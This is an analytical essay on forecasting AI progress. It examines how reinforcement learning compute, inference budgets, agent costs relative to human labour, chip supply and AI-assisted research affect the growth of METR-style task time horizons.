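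Two other developers disclosed even smaller shares for reinforcement learning. Nvidia used under 1% of the base model's pretraining compute for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, and Microsoft used under 0.01% for Phi-4-reasoning. These figures are weaker evidence about frontier models, because both companies first trained their models on reasoning written by other reasoning models and so benefited from compute that someone else had used. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that spending on reinforcement learning was still "small for all players" and that companies were working to raise it to hundreds of millions of dollars and beyond.

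A developer could also exceed the ceiling in the fourth step for a while by running fewer experiments and enlarging its training runs, but this would add less than one doubling of the horizon.

Epoch AI also considered limits other than compute. Reinforcement learning needs difficult tasks with answers that can be checked, and developers might run out of them. The skills might also not carry over to work that is less clearly defined than mathematics and coding. However, Epoch AI noted that better data and algorithms might have caused most of the progress in reasoning models, in which case progress could stay fast after compute growth slowed.

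### What reinforcement learning returns per unit of compute

The philosopher Toby Ord made a more pessimistic case in *How Well Does RL Scale?* in October 2025. He argued that reinforcement learning had been good value only because developers started with so little of it, and that they had almost reached the point where it no longer would be.

Ord started from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, which plot its score on AIME, a mathematics competition, against compute for reinforcement learning and compute for inference. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, but both axes are logarithmic and cover about a factor of 100. Over that range, more inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. The slope for reinforcement learning is about half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning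 alone would take about 10,000 times the compute. A later chart for o3 is consistent with this estimate, showing a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in compute.

Ord compared reinforcement learning with pretraining using two earlier estimates that increasing inference compute 1,000-fold improves performance about as much as increasing training compute 100-fold. Reinforcement learning compute has to grow by twice as many orders of magnitude as inference compute for the same improvement, so it would have to grow 1,000,000-fold to match a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute, which is roughly the increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Ord finds such small gains plausible because a model gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP from reinforcement learning as from predicting the next token.

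The cost of scaling up reinforcement learning depends on how much developers already spend on it. If it adds 1% to the cost of pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining cost. If it already costs as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase makes the whole training run 5.5 times as expensive. As its share grows further, the increase in the total approaches tenfold. Ord estimated that developers had already scaled reinforcement learning about 1,000,000-fold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Repeating that would multiply the total by nearly 1,000,000.

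If the 1,000,000-fold increase had the same effect as a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute, and the elasticity of 0.454 applies, it should have made horizons roughly 8 times longer. Two years of growth at 10× per year instead of 3.3× makes them about 9 times longer. The inputs are too uncertain for this close match to be strong evidence, since Ord's scaling comes mostly from one mathematics competition and the elasticity from models that predate reasoning training. Still, reinforcement learning could have produced a large boost despite very poor returns, provided that the scale-up was enormous and started from almost nothing.

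Ord's slopes also reflect OpenAI's methods from 2024 and 2025. Developers have had strong incentives to improve those methods since then, and better methods would increase the performance gained from each FLOP, as better algorithms did for pretraining.

### Evidence from 2024 and 2025

The strongest support for the third step is that models improved a great deal in those years without a large drop in pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss curve and stressed that loss does not depend on the second stage of training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Anthropic's data show nearly identical loss for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, yet the three scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's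 capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. These comparisons are imperfect because Anthropic did not test all the models in the same configuration.

The differences between subjects also fit this explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an acceleration in three metrics concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. It found none in WeirdML V2, where models work without external tools, a setup that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. However, it might have missed an acceleration there because it had only about a year of earlier data on that benchmark. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks with automatic scoring, so the boost from reinforcement learning should be especially large on them.

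This evidence doesn't separate the effect of doing more reinforcement learning from the effect of discovering how to do it well. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* treats o1's lead over GPT-4o as the result of a major algorithmic innovation, because OpenAI achieved it without much more training compute. On that interpretation, algorithmic progress caused the first jump, and compute growth drove later gains as developers scaled the method up. Compute growth within a fixed budget has to end, but researchers may find another method that takes little compute to scale at first, in which case the boost would not be a one-off.

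### The forecasts so far

Several people turned the argument into forecasts. Epoch AI expected reinforcement learning to catch up with total training compute by about 2026. Ord thought another tenfold increase might bring one more jump beyond GPT-5, after which cheap scaling would be over. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, he said developers would probably return to getting what they could from pretraining, making the future a mix of 2025 and the slower years from 2022 to 2024. In a forecast posted after METR's January 2026 update, horizon growth starts slowing in 2026 and returns fully to seven-month doublings in 2027, though one illustrative path gets there by the end of 2026. By then the boost would have put horizons about two years ahead of the old trend.

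Kinniment and colleagues measured a doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026, which is far from seven months, so the earliest version of the forecast has almost certainly failed. The version that predicts a full return to seven months in 2027 could still prove correct. A doubling time fitted to many models also averages over the whole period in which developers released them, so a slowdown in the latest few months would barely change it.

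The time horizon's growth rate is more impressive than its level. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra estimated that the old trend would take the best models to somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and chose a median forecast of 24 hours to allow for a faster pace. METR's latest figure of up to 27 hours is a little higher than that forecast, though it comes from different tasks. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after its predecessor, had already reached an estimated 12 hours.

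Early in 2026, some readers of METR's data thought that 80% horizons had returned to their old growth rate after o3, though at a higher level, while 50% horizons kept growing at the faster rate. A temporary boost that had ended would produce that pattern in the 80% horizons. But the difference between the two trends is weak evidence of a slowdown, because better results on very hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon.

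### The share in 2026

Whether the boost should be over by now depends on the share of training compute that goes to reinforcement learning, which the leading developers keep secret. The clearest public figure comes from a chart xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, in which reinforcement learning used about as much compute as pretraining. In October 2025, Ord guessed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to an equal split but had not reached it.

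More recent evidence is about absolute amounts. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) compares the resources needed for a complete frontier post-training stage, which includes reinforcement learning, with those needed for pretraining in early 2023. A small group can no longer afford a post-training stage of this kind.

Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that it had trained most of the year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the company clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply there notes that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

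This limits how much reinforcement learning compute can have grown. If reinforcement learning made up half of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run, it used about 80 times as much compute as DeepSeek used for reinforcement learning on R1. Growth of 10× every four months since R1's release in January 2025 would have multiplied R1's amount several hundred thousand times. So for most Claude models, at least, the fastest growth in reinforcement learning compute ended long ago or never happened, yet capabilities kept rising, which Kaplan credits to rapid algorithmic progress.

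The same figure is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the proportional rule. The largest training runs had already passed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2025, and a year later Anthropic was advancing the frontier with less training compute. This is consistent with the rule only if the extra research compute went into experiments that produced much better algorithms.

### What could have kept growth fast

The boost from reinforcement learning spending may have faded roughly on schedule and been replaced by faster pretraining progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's pretraining results since GPT-3.5 and argued that other training methods mostly harness the intelligence that comes from pretraining. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the logarithm of perplexity, a measure of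 how uncertain a model is about the next token. The logarithm fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

Loss fell slowly before the break, which suggests that pretraining did not speed up in 2024 and 2025 and makes reinforcement learning a better explanation for the faster trend in those years. It is a worse explanation for 2026, because loss fell quickly after the break. It would be somewhat coincidental for one source of growth to take over just as another ran out, but less so if developers move their money and researchers to whatever is producing the largest gains. The evidence for the break comes from only a few months of models and a test set drawn from OpenAI's own code. Capability measures have not accelerated by anywhere near a factor of seven, so it is unclear how much the lower loss adds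 to horizons.

Developers may also have gotten the boost from reinforcement learning at different times. After METR published an assessment of Anthropic in November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist looked at each company's best models on Epoch AI's capability index in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's didn't double until late 2025, after which its models took the lead. Each company sped up once, so the second acceleration could have come from large-scale reinforcement learning arriving later at Anthropic.

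This would explain why the industry's trend has stayed fast for longer than a single company's boost could last, and would make a slowdown in 2027 more likely. The explanation fits OpenAI's record less well, though. If the boost was temporary, OpenAI's progress should have slowed again as reinforcement learning took up more of its training compute, but nostalgebraist describes the slope after the 2024 break as roughly constant.

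METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, a period that already included the first reasoning models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the interval around this estimate runs from about 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and that METR attributes most of the increase to AI systems doing research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks reinforcement learning still explains some of the acceleration, because it made progress easier for a given amount of research effort.

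METR's view deserves extra weight because Anthropic gave it data on reinforcement learning and on training compute in each area. Those data are needed to properly test whether a one-off increase in reinforcement learning spending explains the faster trend. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check whether reinforcement learning's share has stopped rising.

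## Whether longer horizons are bought with larger inference budgets

Reasoning models use more compute on each task, so some of the faster growth in time horizons since 2024 could come from spending more on each attempt. Such growth would depend on the price and supply of inference, and would lose most of its practical value once an agent cost more than the person it was meant to replace.

### The cost ratio

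METR's spending per attempt differs from model to model, so a model with a longer horizon than its predecessor may be better, may have used more tokens, or both. Longer tasks also take more steps, so spending per attempt should rise somewhat in any case. A more useful comparison is with the cost of a person doing the same work:

cost ratio = cost of the agent's attempt / cost of a skilled human for the same task

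Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and costs $24 to run on a two-hour task. An engineer paid $120 an hour would cost $240 for the same task, so the cost ratio is 10%. The model's successor has a horizon of four hours, and the engineer would cost $480 for a four-hour task.

| What the successor spends on a four-hour task | Change in spending | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| $24 | none | 5% |
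| $48 | doubles | 10% |
| $96 | quadruples | 20% |

The horizon doubles in every row. If the real trend matched the last row, agents would cost as much as engineers after a little over two more doublings, or about eight months at the most recent pace of doubling.

### What an hour of agent work costs

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord tried to find out which row is closest to the truth. He asked METR for the cost of its tests so that he could plot it against release dates. METR told him this wouldn't work because it runs each model until more tokens stop helping, and sometimes far past that point, so its total spending is a poor measure of what a given horizon costs.

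Ord used a chart that METR published with its GPT-5 results. Each model has a curve showing the horizon it reaches as the limit on spending per task rises. Both axes are logarithmic, so points with the same cost per human hour lie on a straight line with a slope of 1. For each model, Ord drew the cheapest such line that still touches the curve, and he calls the point of contact the sweet spot. Beyond it, a 1% longer horizon requires more than 1% more spending. He also marked a saturation point, where a 1% longer horizon requires 10% more spending.

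At their sweet spots, the models cost between $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and $40 an hour (o3), compared with $120 an hour for a human engineer. Costs rise steeply at longer horizons. GPT-5 costs about $13 an hour at a horizon of 45 minutes and $120 an hour at two hours. Grok 4 costs $13 an hour where its curve flattens, and o3 costs $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half, nearly three times the human rate.

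Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, at both the sweet spot and the saturation point. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, which would mean that METR's trend comes partly from unsustainable growth in inference spending. Practical use of agents would then increasingly lag behind the measured horizons.

He acknowledged several weaknesses. The chart covers few models, and he did not fit a trend line or plot costs against release dates. METR had also estimated the cost of OpenAI's newer reasoning models from the prices of o1, an expensive model, so the highest cost figures may be several times too high. On a later METR chart that counts tokens instead of dollars, OpenAI's models are closer to the rest.

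A 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong reached the opposite conclusion using METR's data on individual runs. For each model, it took solved tasks with lengths within about a quarter of the model's 50% horizon and divided the cost of each run by the cost of a human doing the same task. The median ratio for current frontier models is about 3%, with no upward trend from one model to the next. Among the tasks a model solves, the ratio doesn't rise with task length either. If anything it falls, probably because the few long tasks that models solve are unusually cheap ones.

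The reply also estimated how fast horizons grow when spending is capped at a fraction of the human cost. It fitted one curve to the chance that a model solves a task of a given length and another to the chance that a solved task costs less than the cap. Multiplying the two gives the chance that a model solves the task within the cap, and the "affordable horizon" is the task length at which that chance is 50%. Since 2024 this horizon has doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether the cap is a quarter, an eighth or a thirty-second of the human cost, or there is no cap.

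The two analyses differ mainly because Ord treats a spending limit as the amount spent. To find the horizon at a limit of $10, METR counts every run that would have cost more as a failure and then fits its usual curve. Successes on tasks much longer than the horizon raise that curve. For GPT-5 to reach a horizon of 1.6 hours, the limit has to be high enough to pay for some four-hour tasks. Ord then divides that limit by 1.6 hours to get an hourly cost. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29. By the reply's calculation, Ord's method overstates hourly costs by a factor of 9 for some models and 64 for others.

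This objection seems right about the level of costs. It also undermines Ord's evidence for a trend, since an error that varies by a factor of seven between models could easily create or hide one. Ord's own warning about o1's prices concerns o3 and GPT-5, the models that contribute most to his upward trend. He also commented on a draft of the reply.

The 3% figure understates what agents cost, though, because it leaves out failed attempts. At the 50% horizon, a model fails once for every task it solves. If a failure cost three times as much as a success, each solved task would cost 12% of what a human would, not counting the cost of checking which attempts worked. At 12%, the agent would still be much cheaper than a human. Including failures noticeably raises the median for o1-preview, o1 and o3, which spend heavily on tasks they don't solve, but it doesn't produce an upward trend.

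Spending per attempt can grow quickly even if its ratio to the cost of human labor stays constant. If human labor costs $120 an hour, a cap of one thirty-second of that cost allows $3.75 for a one-hour task and $60 for a sixteen-hour task. The capped trend rules out the last row of the table as a description of recent progress, but because the cap rises with task length, the trend can't show how much horizons would have grown on a fixed allowance of tokens.

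### How horizons respond to the token budget

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has measured how time horizons on cybersecurity tasks change with the token limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports horizons at an 80% success rate. At the current frontier, the horizon is about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. For one recent model, it rises from 40 minutes to 4 hours.

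The limit matters so much because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI looked up the fewest tokens that any agent had needed for each of 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, and found that the number grows roughly in proportion to the time the task takes a person. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed one simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with less than 30 million tokens. (The relationship may be steeper than proportional. AISI reports a fitted exponent of 0.7 to 1.0, but its rough examples are thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. If tokens really grew that fast, cost ratios would rise with task length unless prices fell.)

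Human time predicts token use much less well among tasks of more similar length. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared token use with expert ratings of difficulty on 500 bug-fixing tasks and found a rank correlation of only 0.32. About 7% of the tasks that experts expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task of over an hour. Accuracy also stopped improving in the more expensive runs, where agents often kept viewing and editing the same files. Token use and human time can still grow together over the much wider range from minutes to days.

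Even so, better models explain more of the growth in horizons than bigger budgets do. AISI found that cyber horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024 with the limit held at 2.5 million tokens. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens. That would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to 2.9 months.

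Results on simulated network attacks are similar. AISI gave GPT-4o (August 2024) and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) the same budget of 10 million tokens on a 32-step attack. GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average, while Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Raising the budget tenfold, to 100 million tokens, improved results by at most 59%.

The 14-hour figure needs some caution because it exceeds the longest task in the cyber suite, which is 12 hours. AISI has also said that without the 2.5-million-token cap, the latest models succeed too often for a horizon to be calculated. The agents also had help that few employers could offer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that models in the cyber tests could submit repeatedly and learned whether each answer was correct.

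McFadyen and colleagues tested six models from three generations on five other benchmarks, with token limits 10 to 1,000 times the usual ones. Larger budgets helped a lot in advanced mathematics and command-line tasks. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. More tokens seem to help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code. Most of METR's tasks allow this, so its horizons probably increase more with the budget than horizons for other kinds of work would.

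METR's chart for GPT-5 also shows how much a bigger budget lengthens the horizon. Raising the spending limit from about $10 to $240 lengthens it from 45 minutes (at $13 an hour) to two hours (at $120 an hour). The objection to Ord's hourly costs doesn't apply to this comparison, because it uses the two amounts only as spending limits, and an error in OpenAI's prices would affect both equally.

A third estimate comes from how much inference compute is needed to replace training compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference compute to match the original. Whitfill and colleagues measured an elasticity of 0.454, which means that ten times the training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long, so 25 times the inference compute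 should do about the same.

| Evidence | Increase in budget | Increase in horizon | Budget increase that doubles the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 on METR's tasks | 25× | 2.7× | 10× |
| Exchange rate with training compute | 25× | 2.8× | 9× |
| Current frontier on cyber tasks | 20× | 7× | 3× |

The first two rows agree more closely than would be expected from such rough inputs. The third may be higher because the lower limit cut off many of the longer cyber tasks and because the models are newer.

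If agents cost 3% of what a person does, developers could spend 33 times as much on inference before the two cost the same. That increase alone would add about one and a half doublings of the horizon according to the first row, or a little over three according to the last. At the latest pace, this equals six months to a year of progress, and developers could make this gain only once. The gain in METR's horizons would probably be near the bottom of that range or below it, since METR already lets models run until more tokens stop helping.

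Inference spending could therefore soften the effect of a slowdown in training compute for a while, but not for several years. MIRI adds that on longer tasks, larger models gain more from each additional token. If a developer had to stop scaling up training, inference would then be a poorer substitute on the longer tasks that extend the horizon.

### The expenditure horizon

A time horizon does not specify a budget. This matters little while agents stop improving at a small fraction of the human cost, but it will matter more if they keep improving at budgets that would pay for a person's time. In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed a second measure for that situation. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which the agent and a human make the same progress on an optimization problem. The measure assumes that agents do better than humans with small budgets but run out of ideas sooner,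 so the agent is better value below the horizon and the human is better value above it.

METR studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR concluded that each further 1% reduction takes people roughly 16 hours of work, or $2,500 at $150 an hour. It based this on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates of the work behind each record.

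Six models then started from the record of March 2026, and each could spend up to $10,000 on tokens and GPU time over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no gains distinguishable from statistical noise, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a genuine speedup of about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1%. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only 50–60% of those gains and described most of the changes as "fiddling with knobs."

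The result depends heavily on how expensive human progress is:

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Expenditure horizon of Opus 4.8 | Expenditure horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The comparison is also uneven because the human figure covers only labor, while experiments on GPUs made up 70–90% of most agents' costs. METR left out the contributors' GPU costs because they were modest, at $3,000–4,000 per contributor across all their records. It thinks the agents' experiments were wasteful, but that cheaper ones would not change the comparison much.

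The two oldest models stopped improving after very little spending, whereas GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 kept finding speedups as spending rose into the thousands of dollars, gaining roughly the same amount each time it doubled. If this pattern holds for other work, tests that keep a token limit that was generous in 2025 will increasingly understate what new models can do.

$3,300 would pay for 22 hours of human work, far less than the $250,000 of labor that METR estimates people have put into the whole contest. However, the test did not include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. By November, Kinniment and colleagues found that public models usually matched or beat the skilled people they had tested on coding and optimization tasks. If agents matched or beat people at every budget, the human and agent curves would never cross and the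 expenditure horizon would be undefined. METR suggests that the dollar cost of each further improvement would then be a better measure.

The budget can change which model appears to be ahead. *Infrathon* (2026) tested six models on optimizing AI infrastructure. OpenAI's Astra led after a quarter of the allotted time, but Claude led after half, and the ranking of all six stayed the same from then on. Agents working on a whole system typically needed about 41% of the time to reach 90% of their final score, compared with 25% for a single operation and 12% for a module built from several operations.

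### Whether there will be enough inference

If agents cost a few percent as much as human workers, companies have good reason to run very many of them, and the number of chips may become a tighter constraint than the cost of each task. Agents need a lot of computing hardware because their contexts are so long. To write each new token, a chip must fetch the model's parameters and its stored record of the context so far, so memory speed is a bottleneck as well as arithmetic speed.

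Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how fast Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, could run an open model with a trillion parameters. Together, they could generate about 20 billion tokens a second in response to requests of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million a second for requests of 128,000 tokens, which are typical of long agentic work.

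Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that inference capacity was growing 3.4× a year. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li (2026) later estimated growth for agents specifically and found that capacity had grown nearly twice as much as computing power, which rose 2.6×. The index behind this estimate, described in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), includes memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. A forecast based on arithmetic alone would therefore understate how many agents the world can run.

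Demand seems to be growing faster still. The number of tokens Google processes has risen about 10× a year, and one estimate puts growth across all providers at about the same rate. At that rate, demand outgrows supply by a factor of 2.2 a year on Li's figure and 2.9 on the earlier one. Epoch AI estimates current demand at between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. Existing capacity can easily meet that demand if requests are short, but demand may already exceed capacity if they are long.

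That comparison is less certain than the supply estimates. Nobody outside the companies knows how large the models that process those tokens are, and Google's figure includes automatic search summaries, which need far less than a frontier model. Providers can't process more tokens than their chips allow, so past growth of 10× a year must have drawn on spare capacity, smaller models or more efficient software. That growth can continue only as long as providers can keep drawing on these.

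A compute shortage would have little direct effect on measured horizons. In AISI's cyber tests, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At $10 a run, eight attempts at each of METR's 228 tasks would cost about $18,000, and METR could probably still afford the test at several times that price.

A compute shortage would have more effect on what people pay. According to Epoch AI, the price of a given level of performance has been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. It expects that in a shortage, the price of frontier models would rise for those willing to pay, while everyday users would move to smaller, cheaper models. Those users would not necessarily lose abilities they already have, because small models soon catch up with older large ones. But models with longer time horizons would take longer to spread from the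 first buyers to everyone else. The gap that Ord predicted between measured horizons and practical use could therefore still appear, because of scarce compute rather than rising token use.

A chip shortage could indirectly slow horizon growth. Reinforcement learning requires a model to generate enormous numbers of attempts, so it competes with customers for chips. Developers' own agents also compete for them. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, has recently doubled about every month. A developer short of chips would have to choose between selling inference and using it for research. Selling it would bring in money for more chips, but research compute would grow more slowly until those chips arrived.

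## Whether AI-driven research can replace growth in compute

A developer that runs short of chips could still lengthen time horizons by finding better algorithms with the chips it has. The proportional rule allows for little of this, because it treats experiment compute as the only input to algorithmic progress. That simplification was tolerable while people did all the research and OpenAI's staff roughly doubled each year. AI systems that do research could increase research labour much faster. The most serious objection to forecasting an input-based slowdown is that algorithmic progress might then continue at its usual pace, or even speed up, after compute growth slowed.

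In the extreme case, called software-only acceleration, AI systems improve algorithms, the better algorithms produce AI systems that are better at research, and progress keeps speeding up without any new chips. A weaker effect would be enough to make the forecast wrong, because AI-driven research only has to make up for the shortfall in compute.

### Ten times the researchers on the same chips

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a CES production function (the letters stand for constant elasticity of substitution):

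*R* = [ *α* · *L*^*ρ* + (1 − *α*) · *E*^*ρ* ]^(1/*ρ*)

*R* is research effort, which replaces experiment compute in the equation for algorithmic progress. *L* is effective research labour from people and AI systems combined. *E* is experiment compute, and *α* is the weight on labour. *ρ* sets how easily labour and experiment compute can replace each other, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − *ρ*).

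Suppose labour and compute start in balance with equal weights, and labour then increases while compute stays the same. The last three columns give the speed of research relative to the start.

| *ρ* | Elasticity of substitution | 10× labour | 1,000× labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect substitutes) | infinite | 5.5× | 500× | no limit |
| 0.61 | 2.58 | 4.6× | 330× | no limit |
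| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1 | 3.2× | 32× | no limit |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8× | 10× | 32× |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4× | 4.9× | 5.7× |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8× | 2× | 2× |
| −∞ (strict complements) | 0 | 1× | 1× | 1× |

In the Cobb-Douglas case, each input receives a fixed share of spending, and *R* simplifies to *L*^*α* · *E*^(1 − *α*). With strict complements, the scarcer input determines *R*, so extra researchers add nothing unless labour is the scarcer input. If *ρ* is negative, adding labour alone cannot raise *R* above a certain limit.

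With ten times the labour, though, the gain would be 2.4× with a ceiling of 5.7× and 3.2× with no ceiling. Nobody can measure research productivity precisely enough to tell those apart, so a few years of AI-assisted research will not show whether a ceiling exists.

The table also gives the speed of research only at the moment labour increases. The gain then fades because ideas get harder to find. Suppose that, in the Cobb-Douglas case, experiment compute stays fixed and labour increases tenfold once. If algorithms had been improving 3.5× a year and the ratio *λ*/*β* is 0.95 (with *λ* = 1), research runs 3.2 times as fast at first but returns to its old pace after six months, by which time algorithms are three times as efficient. At the old pace, that improvement would have taken about ten months. Progress is then slower than before the increase, so research labour has to keep growing to replace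 growth in compute.

Software-only acceleration needs still more, because improved algorithms must themselves supply the extra labour. With the same numbers, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency would have to multiply effective labour by a little over four. A factor of two might come almost automatically, if more efficient models let the same chips run twice as many copies. The remaining factor of a little over two would have to come from smarter or faster AI researchers.

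### The argument about a ceiling

In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Ege Erdil argued that compute would bottleneck AI research. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quotes and disputes the essay. Erdil conceded that nobody had a good estimate of *ρ* for AI research, but labour and capital are often complements in other parts of the economy. One study of US manufacturing estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, which corresponds to a *ρ* of about −0.4. Erdil argued that this value would be enough to make a software-only acceleration fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold.

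Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought note, accepts the logic but doubts that figures from manufacturing apply. Economists' estimates of *ρ* run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap the speed of algorithmic progress at between about 2 and 100 times today's. These estimates mostly come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of two, but the argument works only if they hold over several orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise around whichever input is plentiful.

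The data also cover increases in the number of workers, not in their ability. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one. Their median answer was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but the difference between more researchers and better ones matters because a smarter researcher can get more out of each experiment.

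Davidson's most useful point is that the scarce input is experiments, which need less compute as algorithms improve. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of experiments the world can run near the scale of the largest training runs has fallen over the past ten years, apparently without slowing algorithmic progress. This weakens the objection that only experiments near that scale count and that a fixed stock of chips can run only a fixed number of them. A compute slowdown would even help a little, because if the largest training runs stopped growing, experiments at a given fraction of their size would stop needing more compute.

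Davidson's weakest argument is that a ceiling below ten times today's speed is implausible. It rests on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour, such as stopping failed experiments earlier and running smaller ones. A sceptic can accept a lower ceiling instead. Davidson settled on a *ρ* between −0.2 and 0, and gave a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

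Data from AI companies have not resolved this. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to make two estimates of the elasticity, roughly 0 and 2.58, which are near opposite ends of the table. The data end before AI systems did much of the research, so the labour they measure is human.

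### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR studied Anthropic to find out whether AI was already speeding up research at a leading developer. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there, ending in late October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

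Their main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do, as possible reasons for the gap.

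METR is confident that training compute did not grow faster and so cannot explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up, though it thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. AI systems working on their own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

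Readers cannot check much of this because the evidence that Anthropic redacted includes METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and its details on bottlenecks, both of which they would want when judging the effects of a compute slowdown.

The index's 1.9-fold acceleration is also not a measurement of growth in the time horizon, which has not clearly sped up in the same way. In January 2026, METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 or 109 days since 2024, depending on the task suite. If its growth had then accelerated 1.9 times, the doubling time would be about 50 days. In November, Kinniment and colleagues estimated it at 3.6 months, or 110 days. This is only a loose comparison, because they used harder tasks and public models from every developer, and a fitted trend takes time to reflect a change.

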